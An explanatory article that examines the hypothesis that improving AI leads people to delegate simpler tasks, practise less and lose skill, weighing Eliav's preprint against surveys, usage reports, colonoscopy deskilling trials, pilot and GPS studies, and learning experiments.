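# Delegation feedback loops: whether better AI leads people to practise less and rely on it more

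## The hypothesis and where it comes from

The delegation feedback loop is the hypothesis that as artificial intelligence (AI) gets better at people's work, they hand over simpler and simpler tasks, practise less, lose some of their ability, and therefore hand over still more. The name comes from Netanel Eliav's *The Cognitive Divergence*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Eliav starts with the example of a professional who asks an AI assistant for a two-sentence reply declining a meeting, which would take perhaps thirty seconds to write unaided. The assistant produces the reply at once, and the professional copies it and moves on.

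One such email does no harm. What worries Eliav is the habit, and he sets out where it leads in four steps:

1. AI systems become more capable, and also faster, cheaper and easier to reach. The delegation threshold (the lowest task complexity at which a person hands a task to AI) falls. People who once wanted help with an essay now want help with a reply.
2. They do less of the work themselves, so they miss the practice in composing, concentrating and holding several things in mind that the work would have given them.
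3. Abilities that depend on regular use weaken.
4. With weaker ability, people find more tasks worth handing over. The threshold falls again.

In the proposed feedback loop, people delegate tasks to AI, practise them less, become less able to do them, and so delegate more. Better AI encourages delegation, but it is not really part of the loop, because it comes from laboratories and people's delegation does not cause it. If the loop is strong, it would continue for a while even if AI stopped improving.

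### The terms

Delegation means having an AI system do a task, or the thinking part of a task, that the person would otherwise do. Not all AI use is delegation. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student with a maths problem, who can let the AI submit the answer, read through its solution, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. A student who asks only for the suggestion still does most of the thinking. The philosopher Andy Clark similarly distinguishes delegating to AI from cooperating with it, as Pillay reports in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026). A survey that counts every kind of use together therefore overestimates delegation.

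Psychologists have a broader term, cognitive offloading, for using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) includes cases as simple as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Asking an AI to write a letter is also offloading, but the AI composes the text rather than just storing it, as a notebook would.

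Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, attributes it to disuse and adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", where a beginner fails to form an ability because AI did the work that would have formed it. Deskilling shows up as a fall in someone's unaided performance. Never-skilling involves no such fall, so researchers can find it only by comparing the beginner with others who learned without AI. In an older sociological sense, which *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies* applies to elder care in Sweden, deskilling means the erosion or displacement of skills that a job used to value, even if no worker has forgotten anything.

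In a reinforcing loop, a change has effects that lead to more of the same change. Eliav sees another such loop in short online videos, where heavy viewing seems to reduce how long people can sustain attention, which makes them choose shorter videos. A reinforcing loop can still settle if each round adds less than the one before.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The hypothesis combines three separate claims: people use AI more, using AI weakens their ability, and weakened ability causes them to use AI more. They form a loop only if all three are true.

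Rising use is the easiest to show. Eliav cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, in which over 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. But a useful tool like this would have spread even if nobody had lost any skill.

Experiments support the claim about ability. In one that Cash and colleagues describe, high school students practised new mathematics with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them. They did better than students without AI during practice, but worse on a later test where nobody could use AI. Cash and colleagues write that handing practice to AI will "almost certainly" get in the way of learning skills. They are much less sure about its effect on basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Training studies have found these hard to improve in any general way, so they may be hard to erode as well. Eliav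 lists working memory and attention alongside writing skill among the things that fade without use, but the hypothesis looks considerably more plausible for writing skill than for the other two.

News coverage has overstated even this evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at MIT recorded brain activity in people writing essays with and without a chatbot. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, headlines then announced that ChatGPT was making people dumber. Kosmyna had to explain that the findings were preliminary, concerned brain activity during one task, and did not show lasting damage.

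The feedback loop requires weakened ability to cause more AI use, and proof that AI users lose ability would not establish this. Someone who notices that her writing has become clumsy may hand more of it to AI, or she may become alarmed and write the next email herself. It is also possible that her ability has not declined at all. Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, told Pillay that having less incentive to use a mental faculty is different from losing the capacity to use it. He said that maps gave people less reason to memorise routes but left them able to do so. If the same is true of AI, people could delegate more every year because it is convenient, and their usage records would look just like those of people in a feedback loop.

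Much of the writing on over-reliance describes only one direction of cause and effect. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, treat deskilling as a result of relying on AI too much, which is the first half of the loop. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026), which is about education, describes a full loop in which offloading leads to less effort and to overtrust, overtrust weakens learners' sense of agency, and learners who doubt themselves depend on the AI more. Some of these links come from students' own reflections, such as the remark that stressed students who see no other option slip easily into casual AI use. Such remarks are good grounds for a hypothesis, but they cannot show how strong any link is. The route through confidence and stress also differs somewhat from Eliav's, which runs through lost ability.

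### The limits Eliav sets

A reader might object that a loop like this can be made to fit any result. Eliav grants that the objection has merit and responds by limiting his claims in three ways.

The loop applies only to tasks that people could do themselves. Asking an AI to go through a document of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) does not reduce a person's practice, since they would not have managed it anyway. A large rise in AI use could therefore come mostly from tasks outside the loop.

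Eliav also does not blame AI for earlier declines in attention. He relies on observations of office workers by Gloria Mark and her colleagues, who found that the average time on one screen before switching fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to about 47 seconds in 2016–2020. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Eliav attributes the fall mainly to social media and smartphones, and his hypothesis covers only the period after AI came into wide use.

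The last limit is that the loop may be reversible, though his support for this is thin. He cites a 2018 trial of limiting social media to 30 minutes a day, with 143 participants, as evidence that attention partly recovers. But elsewhere in his paper he describes the result as better well-being over three weeks, and the trial's title refers to loneliness and depression. The trial did not involve AI or any skill lost to AI. By contrast, the mathematical model of delegation and skill in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts that recovery becomes prohibitively slow once ability is close to zero.

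These limits usefully narrow the hypothesis but leave open what result would refute it. Settling that requires a study, and Eliav acknowledges that none exists. He calls the missing long-term evidence "the weakest link in the argument" and presents the loop as a hypothesis that needs testing. He also says that existing evidence supports each component separately, which overstates the evidence. His paper has sections of evidence on the falling threshold, lost practice and weakening ability, but none on whether weaker ability makes people delegate more, and without that link there is no loop. He proposes a preregistered study that would follow a treatment group and a control group for three to five years and measure them every six months.

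Researchers with no stake in his hypothesis describe the same gap. Cash and colleagues consider it far too early to say what long-term offloading to AI does to people. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers more than 500 studies and still calls the erosion of higher-order abilities by generative AI "hypothesized". Researchers who build AI systems have hardly studied deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts from the leading AI conferences of 2022 to 2025 and found no papers on it.

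### The Effective Context Span

The other half of Eliav's paper, and the source of its title, is a comparison between how much text AI models can take in and how much people do. On the AI side he uses the context window, the largest amount of text a model can process at once. By his account it grew from 512 tokens in 2017 to 2,000,000 in 2026. For people he invents a counterpart, the Effective Context Span: the amount of text a reader takes in, understands and remembers from one document under everyday digital conditions. He computes it as

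*span = session length × reading speed × scaling factor*

Reading speed has a solid basis. A meta-analysis of 190 studies gives 238 words a minute, and at 1.33 tokens a word that makes 5.28 tokens a second. Session length is the total time a person spends reading one document, returns included. The scaling factor is meant to capture rereading, which lets people absorb more than a single pass would give them. The two results that matter are:

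- 2004: 1,515 s × 5.28 tokens/s × 2.0 ≈ 16,000 tokens
- 2026: 284 s × 5.28 tokens/s × 1.2 ≈ 1,800 tokens

He divides two million by 1,800 to get his headline ratio of 1,111 to 1. After allowing for models' uneven use of long inputs, he puts the ratio between 56 to 1 and 111 to 1.

Eliav states that the session lengths and scaling factors are modelling assumptions, not measurements. The session lengths, 1,515 and 284, are also strangely exact for estimates. They are what you get by dividing 16,000 by 5.28 and 2.0, and 1,800 by 5.28 and 1.2, so the round totals may well have come first. Mark's observations end in 2020, on a plateau that she regards as a new equilibrium. The span keeps falling to 2026 only because Eliav assumes shorter sessions and less rereading. When he holds the scaling factor at 2.0 throughout, he gets 3,000 tokens for 2026, but that figure still depends on shrinking sessions,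 which he attributes partly to AI. He concedes that this is circular, because his measure of the gap that AI is supposed to create is based partly on an effect he expects AI to have.

Even if the numbers were right, they would not test any link of the loop. A context window is a maximum that few users approach, while the human span is an average of how people behave, as Eliav himself points out. Neither measures which tasks people hand over or how well they do without AI. The request to decline a meeting would have fitted easily into the 512 tokens of 2017, so the growth to two million tokens is not why people started delegating such emails.

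### Bainbridge and the operators

The worry about lost practice is older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks where a machine did the routine control and a human operator stood by for emergencies. She argued that this arrangement erodes the skill it depends on. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching "may now be an inexperienced one", and may make the process swing around its target when he takes over. People also need to use knowledge often to retrieve it efficiently. And the operator takes over just when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by controlling them manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. Her final irony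 was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and warns that people who continually use them lose the ability to oversee them.

Bainbridge describes operators losing practice and then skill, but her account has no step in which lost skill leads to more delegation. Engineers decided what to automate, so an operator whose skills had declined could not respond by automating more. Where operators did have some choice, they could choose less automation. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. With an AI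 assistant, the person who has fallen out of practice also decides whether to write the next email or hand it over.

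## How people decide which tasks are worth handing over

Someone who could decline a meeting in thirty seconds has to decide whether it is worth asking an AI assistant to do it. Eliav describes this choice with the delegation threshold, but he defines it backwards. He calls it the level of complexity "below which an individual chooses to delegate". On that definition, a person whose threshold falls delegates less, because fewer tasks are simple enough to be below it. Yet Eliav says that a falling threshold means more delegation, which makes sense only if people delegate the tasks above the threshold and keep the ones below it.

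The same slip recurs in the last step of his loop, where he writes that as people's capacity declines, additional tasks fall below it. Fewer do, because the tasks that have become too hard for them now lie above it. Elsewhere he uses "below the threshold" for tasks that a person could do unaided, which describes her ability rather than her choice. These slips don't refute the hypothesis, but anyone who took the printed definition literally would count a decline in AI use as evidence for the loop.

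### The two edges

People also keep tasks that are too hard for the AI to do well enough. They therefore delegate tasks between this upper limit and the lower threshold, below which a task is too trivial to be worth handing over.

The upper limit on the tasks worth handing over has risen fast. METR measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In everyday use the limit is more gradual. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in conversations from November 2025, complex tasks offered larger time savings but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, failed at them more often.

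Eliav's hypothesis concerns the lower edge. A fall there would be the more telling sign of the habit he worries about, because it would mean that people had begun to delegate tasks they find easy. But the lower edge is a slightly odd place to look for lost practice. A programmer misses far more practice by handing over a day's work she could have done herself than by handing over an email, and she can't hand over a day's work until the upper edge rises.

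### What sets the lower edge

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates what could move the lower edge. It assumes for now that people care only about time.

Take a task that needs *c* minutes from someone at full skill. Write *h* for a person's skill, with *h* = 1 for full skill, so that she needs *c/h* minutes to do the task herself. Using the AI costs her *f* minutes of friction (opening it, explaining the task, waiting and reading the answer) however small the task is. It also costs some checking, which grows with the task and takes *v × c* minutes. She delegates when doing the task herself would take longer:

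*c/h > f + v × c*

Collecting the terms in *c* gives the lower edge, written c\*:

*c\* = f / (1/h − v)*

This works as long as *1/h* is larger than *v*. If checking takes as long as doing the task, delegation never pays.

| Situation | Friction *f* | Checking *v* | Skill *h* | Lower edge c\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, full skill | 2 min | 0.5 | 1 | 4 min |
| Better AI, full skill | 1 min | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 min |
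| Better AI, weakened skill | 1 min | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 min |
| Early AI, weakened skill | 2 min | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.67 min |

With the early AI, a person at full skill does every task under 4 minutes herself. Better AI lowers that cutoff to 1.25 minutes, even though she has lost no skill. If her skill then drops by a fifth, the cutoff falls to 0.95 minutes. In this example, skill loss explains about a tenth of the total fall.

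If her skill drops first, while the AI is still poor, her lower edge falls from 4 minutes to 2.67, and better AI then lowers it to 0.95. The start and end are the same as before, but skill loss now explains about 44% of the fall. Its share is smaller when the AI improves first, because better AI pushes the edge so low that skill loss can't lower it much further. In real life the two changes would overlap, and there would be no single correct way to divide the fall between them. Someone who sees only that the lower edge fell cannot tell whether skill loss played any part.

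The calculation probably overstates the skill effect a little. It assumes that a person who has become slower at a task still checks the AI's version as quickly as before. Bainbridge's operators needed their old skills to supervise the machine, which suggests that checking slows down too. If it slows down in the same proportion, the formula becomes *c\* = f × h / (1 − v)*, and weakened skill moves the edge from 4 minutes to 3.2 with the early AI, and from 1.25 to 1.0 with the better one. Weaker skill still increases delegation, but by less, because checking the AI's work also takes longer.

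Eliav's email takes thirty seconds to write, which is below even the lowest edge in the table, 0.95 minutes. At full skill and with no checking, asking for the email saves time only if the friction is under thirty seconds, which is quite possible for a one-sentence request. For tasks this small, whether delegating saves time depends almost entirely on friction, and halving the friction halves the lower edge.

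Handing over a task can become easier even if the underlying model doesn't improve. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points to companies putting AI into products that people already use, such as the AI mode in Google Search or Meta AI in WhatsApp and Messenger. An AI reply button in an email program could suddenly make it easier for millions of people to delegate their replies, even though their own skills hadn't changed.

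Checking time can also fall because people stop checking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their AI agents. Employees instead build tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users, and the company is studying itself, but the pressure to check less would exist anywhere that agents produce text faster than people can read it. In the example above, a user of the early AI who stopped checking would cut *v* from 0.5 to zero and her lower edge from 4 minutes to 2. She would delegate simpler tasks with the same AI and the same skill, at a greater risk of error.

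### Confidence, effort and trust

People decide whether to hand over a task based on a rough sense of how good they are at it, how tiresome it is and how far they can rely on the AI. Any of these judgements can be wrong.

In their review of cognitive offloading, Risko and Gilbert propose that people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own mental abilities, and that these judgements can be mistaken. The *h* that matters for the choice is then the skill a person thinks she has. Someone at full skill who believes she is at 0.8 will behave as if her lower edge were 2.67 minutes. In principle, a loop could continue for a while because people lose confidence, even if they lose no ability.

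Effort is the second influence. A minute of composing an awkward email may feel much longer than a minute of waiting for an AI to do it. If each minute of her own work feels as long to her as *w* minutes of dealing with the AI, the formula becomes *c\* = f / (w/h − v)*. With the early AI, full skill and *w* = 1.5, the lower edge falls from 4 minutes to 2, so she delegates some tasks that she could finish sooner herself.

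Distaste for effort may grow with AI use. Eliav cites a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking (Gerlich, 2025). Gerlich uses the term "cognitive laziness", which Eliav describes as a decline in the inclination to think deeply. That inclination is part of *w*, while Eliav's loop depends on a change in *h*. The finding is also an association from one study, so AI use may have made people less inclined to think, or people who dislike thinking hard may use more AI.

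The third influence is perceived quality. Eliav relies on Kim and colleagues (2026), who argue in a conceptual review that the availability, quality and fluency of tools shape the threshold for delegating. Fluency is a questionable guide, because an AI can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. A person who trusts smooth prose checks less and so delegates more, whether or not the AI is reliable.

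### Evidence that the threshold has fallen

Eliav writes that the threshold for handing a task to AI fell in 30 months from essay-writing to two-sentence emails, but he compares different kinds of evidence. For the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he lists essays, code and complex questions as the dominant uses. For 2024–2025, he lists uses that someone had documented, including short email drafts and rephrasing single sentences. The most common uses at one date will nearly always look more demanding than the simplest uses at another. To show a fall, he would need to compare the simplest tasks, or the share of simple tasks, at both dates.

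The surveys Eliav cites do not show whether people have started to delegate simpler tasks. In a YouGov survey, 15% of internet users in the United States had used AI to write emails as of March 2024. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 58% of employees deliberately used AI at work. Each figure covers only one point in time, and the YouGov figure does not separate two-line replies from delicate two-page letters to clients. Eliav also cites a controlled experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%. This is good evidence that delegating can save time, but the experiment did not test whether people have begun to delegate simpler tasks.

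His largest dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025. Programming requests, which often exceed 20,000 tokens, drove the growth, while prompts in all other categories stayed short and fairly steady in length over the months for which the company has category data. This is evidence that people began handing over harder tasks, but not that they began handing over easier ones. If people kept sending 1,500-token prompts and added 20,000-token coding prompts until these made up about a quarter of all requests, the average would reach 6,000 without any change in the easiest tasks people hand over.

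Eliav knows that the average points upwards, but replies that the most common kind of request in the OpenRouter data is still short. He sees many simple delegations alongside the growing number of complex ones. Aubakirova and colleagues write that the median request is no longer a simple question but part of a longer process in which the AI calls on tools. Both statements could be true, since the most common request and the median request can differ. But even a very large number of short requests would only show that people delegate simple tasks today. To show that the threshold for delegating is falling, that number would have to grow within the same group of people.

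Prompt length is a poor measure of difficulty. "Write my dissertation proposal" is a short prompt for a big task, and someone can paste in a forty-page contract just to ask what date is on it. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of the prompts, so they worked from records of size and timing, plus category labels that software had assigned to about 0.25% of the traffic.

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the share of "directive" conversations, in which a user delegates a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39%. The same edition found more creation of programs and less debugging, which suggests that some users were getting in one exchange what used to take them several. These users may have been handing over more of each task, and not necessarily choosing simpler tasks.

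The next year's data does show what looks like a shift towards simple tasks. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of conversations from February in its March edition. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, the average value of a task, measured by the hourly wage of the occupations that do such work, had fallen from $49.3 in January 2025 to $47.9. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to simple factual queries about things like sports results, the weather and products to buy.

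That is a fall of less than 3%, and wages are only a rough measure of complexity. More importantly, the mix of users changed. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up, many of them after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. If newcomers ask simple questions, the average task becomes simpler even if existing users behave as before. Someone who asks Claude for the weather would otherwise have looked it up, so they miss hardly any practice.

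The March edition also found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks. This points in the opposite direction, since long-standing users might be expected to bring more trivial tasks if long use steadily lowered their thresholds. But it is weak evidence, because these users may hand over more small tasks as well as more large ones, and the large ones would hide the small ones in an average. They may also have been different from the start. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*, an account of the June 2026 edition, notes that early adopters were highly technical and that the most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

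For that June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of users for the first time. People who used Claude in the most automated way also expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year. Their forecast may be right, but it is not a record of tasks they have already given up. In the June data, people drafted business emails with Claude most often in mid-morning. Eliav's opening scene is therefore common enough to have a daily peak, but it remains unclear how simple the emails are and who used to write them unaided.

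By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT every week, according to a figure Epoch AI takes from OpenAI's own report, *How People Use ChatGPT*. This measures how widely people use the tool, not how simple the tasks they give it are.

### A survey in three waves

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, come closest to observing a change in the threshold for handing tasks to AI. They surveyed students and staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. The share who used AI for "regular works", meaning routine tasks, rose from 19.0% to 50.0% and then to 65.2%, while the share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. On the face of it, these increases are consistent with a falling threshold.

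The three percentages for routine work come from very small groups (4 of 21 people, 18 of 36, and 15 of 23). Participants volunteered through mailing lists, classes and lab activities, and some dropped out between waves while others joined. Hümmer and colleagues call this a panel, but they compare whole waves and do not follow individuals. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. If students use AI for routine work more than staff do, some of the rise comes from the change in who answered. The study had no control group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests and described their results as exploratory.

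Routine tasks are also not necessarily simple, and the survey asked about simple problems separately. Use of AI for simple problems fell slightly over the three waves, from 61.9% to 58.0% to 56.5%. For difficult problems, it was about 52% in the first two waves and rose to 73.9% in the third. Use for "formulations", which presumably includes the wording of emails, fell from 66.7% to 43.5%. Taken at face value, these figures show people extending their use of AI to harder tasks but not to simpler ones.

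The small samples weaken this result too. If the first and third waves are treated as independent random samples, the drop of about 5 percentage points in AI use for simple problems has a margin of error of roughly 29 points either way, so a real rise of 20 points would fit the data. The survey also recorded only whether people used AI for simple problems, not how often. Someone who went from one trivial request a week to thirty a day would have given the same answer in every wave. Nor did using AI always mean delegating, since participants mostly described solving simple problems themselves and using AI, if at all, as a check.

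The survey's test problems avoid some of these difficulties because they stayed the same, while people's idea of a "simple" problem could change. The easiest was "What is 20% of 150?" Nobody asked ChatGPT in the first wave, about 11% did in the second, and 4.5%, a single person, did in the third. The lower-edge formula would predict such low use for a task of a few seconds, whatever people think of the AI, because the friction alone outweighs the effort of doing the sum.

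The second problem was to identify a right-angled triangle using Pythagoras' theorem. The share of people who asked ChatGPT went from 26.3% to 25.0% to 43.5% across the three waves, while the share who rated the problem as simple fell from 55.0% to 39.1%. This result looks more like Eliav's loop than any other in the study, because people found the same problem harder and handed it over more often. But the third wave had a larger proportion of students and a smaller proportion of postgraduates than the first, so it may have contained more people who had never been confident in geometry. On the two hardest problems, ChatGPT use changed in opposite directions, falling from 72.2% to 59.1% on a probability question and rising from 41.2% to 63.6% on a problem about maximising profit under constraints.

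In the survey, the share of participants who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, while AI use for difficult problems rose. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that confidence fell as reliance grew. It is just as possible that lower confidence led to more reliance, or that the mix of participants changed. The confidence figures also don't measure what anyone could do without AI. Neither do the test scores, which hardly changed overall (75.0% correct in the first wave, 72.3% in the third), because participants were free to use ChatGPT on the problems.

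Trust in the AI rose. Its average reliability rating went from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale, and the share of people who thought all its answers to simple problems were correct went from 22.2% to 47.8%. If lack of trust were the main reason people didn't delegate simple tasks, we would expect them to have delegated more, but there was no sign of this in the survey. Perhaps friction mattered more, or perhaps 23 people are too few to tell. The paper also gives the third wave's accuracy on the profit problem as 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another, which makes it harder to trust small differences in its results.

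### What a direct measurement would need

Most of this evidence leaves out the tasks that people kept for themselves, because usage records contain only the ones they handed over. If someone's log shows twice as many short emails this year, her threshold for handing over a task may have fallen, or she may have a new job with twice as many emails to answer. To find that threshold, a researcher needs data on both the tasks she handed over and the ones she kept.

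This would mean following the same people over time and recording all of their tasks in certain weeks, including those they did unaided. Each task would need a complexity rating that does not depend on the person's own impression, because a task seems harder to someone who has become worse at it. One candidate is the rating that Anthropic began giving each sampled conversation in its January 2026 edition. According to The Decoder, it estimates how long a human would need without AI, which is very nearly the *c* of the formula. However, Claude produces the estimates, so someone would have to check them against measured human times, particularly for tasks of under a minute, where an error of thirty seconds matters a great deal.

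A cheaper method would be to give participants a fixed set of tasks every few months, ranging from perhaps fifteen seconds to twenty minutes of skilled work, and let them choose whether to do each one or delegate it. Their lower edge would be the task length at which they delegate half the time. The choice would have to have real consequences for them, such as taking up their own time, because people who know that a researcher is watching may do more of the work themselves than they would on a busy day.

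The researcher would also have to time the friction and the checking, and measure people's skill with no-AI probes, which are randomly chosen tasks that they must do alone. Without the probes, she could see someone's lower edge drop from 4 minutes to 1.25 but not know whether that person had lost any skill.

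## What happens to ability when practice falls

A low score on a test taken without AI can have several explanations. Suppose someone who has used AI for all her letters for a year writes a poor one unaided. She may have lost a skill she once had, or she may never have acquired it because AI wrote her letters from the start. She may still be able to write well but no longer try as hard. Or her memory and reasoning may have weakened in general, which would affect other tasks too.

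These four outcomes affect the loop differently. Someone who is putting in less effort could reverse that in an afternoon, while someone who never learned a skill has to start from the beginning. Writers on deskilling often cite studies of all four together, so it helps to check which outcome each study measured.

### Losing a skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination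 determined whether it was switched on. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software's introduction.

| Period | Software on? | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

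Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative fall of about 21%. The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

The bottom row shows that even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although such software raised detection by about 8 points in the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated too much for the software to make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers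 had no data on how long each inspection took.

Lost practice is a weak explanation for the fall in detection rate. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the second period, only 18% fewer than before, and that count omits the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors with almost three decades of experience seem unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months because they practised slightly less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Romańczyk also speculated about over-reliance, according to Fortune (2025). If they are right, the study measured a drop in effort or attention, and the doctors' skill may have been intact.

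A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. The rise from the first phase to the last almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

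Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as further reassurance a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without the software held up over three years. But doctors could also have improved for other reasons in that time.

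The Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss of ability. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been small, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

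Airline pilots have had much longer to lose practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. The study had no test results from before these pilots flew automated aircraft, so it shows which skills were weak but only suggests that they had declined.

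Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more lifetime experience of satellite navigation (GPS) had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way through a virtual environment. Three years later, they retested 13 of the drivers, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in between. We would expect this pattern from disuse, and it is some evidence against Gilbert's view that maps left people's ability to memorise routes intact. But the retested group was very small, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS. Someone who moved to a new city, or whose memory was already getting worse, might have used it more for that reason.

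### Never acquiring it

The evidence is firmer for people who are still learning, mainly because researchers have been able to randomly assign them to use AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the school mathematics experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, with almost a thousand high school students in Turkey. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a standard chatbot raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A tutor version that gave hints did not lower exam grades. The students took each exam soon after practising, so the result shows what they failed to learn that day but is weak evidence of what they would have remembered a year later.

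Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working adults. They gave 52 software engineers a programming task that required an unfamiliar Python library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a comprehension test afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Yao notes that participants who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study tested only 52 people in a single session.

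The same problem can affect factual knowledge. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read up on a topic with either a search engine or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without using either tool. The AI group spent less time learning and wrote shorter advice that readers found less helpful. They had learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten more, because the AI had done the summarising.

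#### Programmers over several years

All of these experiments were short. Yao's own study covers much longer periods, but without random assignment. It uses records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete for ratings. Yao could not see who used AI, so he built an indicator of AI use from how people practised: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

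His main analysis compares 6,690 people who remained active after the release of ChatGPT. Most of them were not on the rosters of two major in-person contests that ban AI. Among those not on the rosters, an AI-like pattern that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain across everyone was about 300 points. Among those on the rosters, there was no clear relationship. In one of the contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, competitors who had joined Codeforces in the AI era tended to have higher team scores if their practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern.

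Yao's explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better. This would fit the experiments, but the indicator may measure something other than AI use. Practice styles did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. The difference between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard problems, which AI handled worst, and absent on the easiest ones. Codeforces ratings come from unsupervised contests, so some users may have had AI help there too. The positive contest result is based on 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the indicator does measure AI use, 18 points out of 300 means that these users were still improving, but more slowly.

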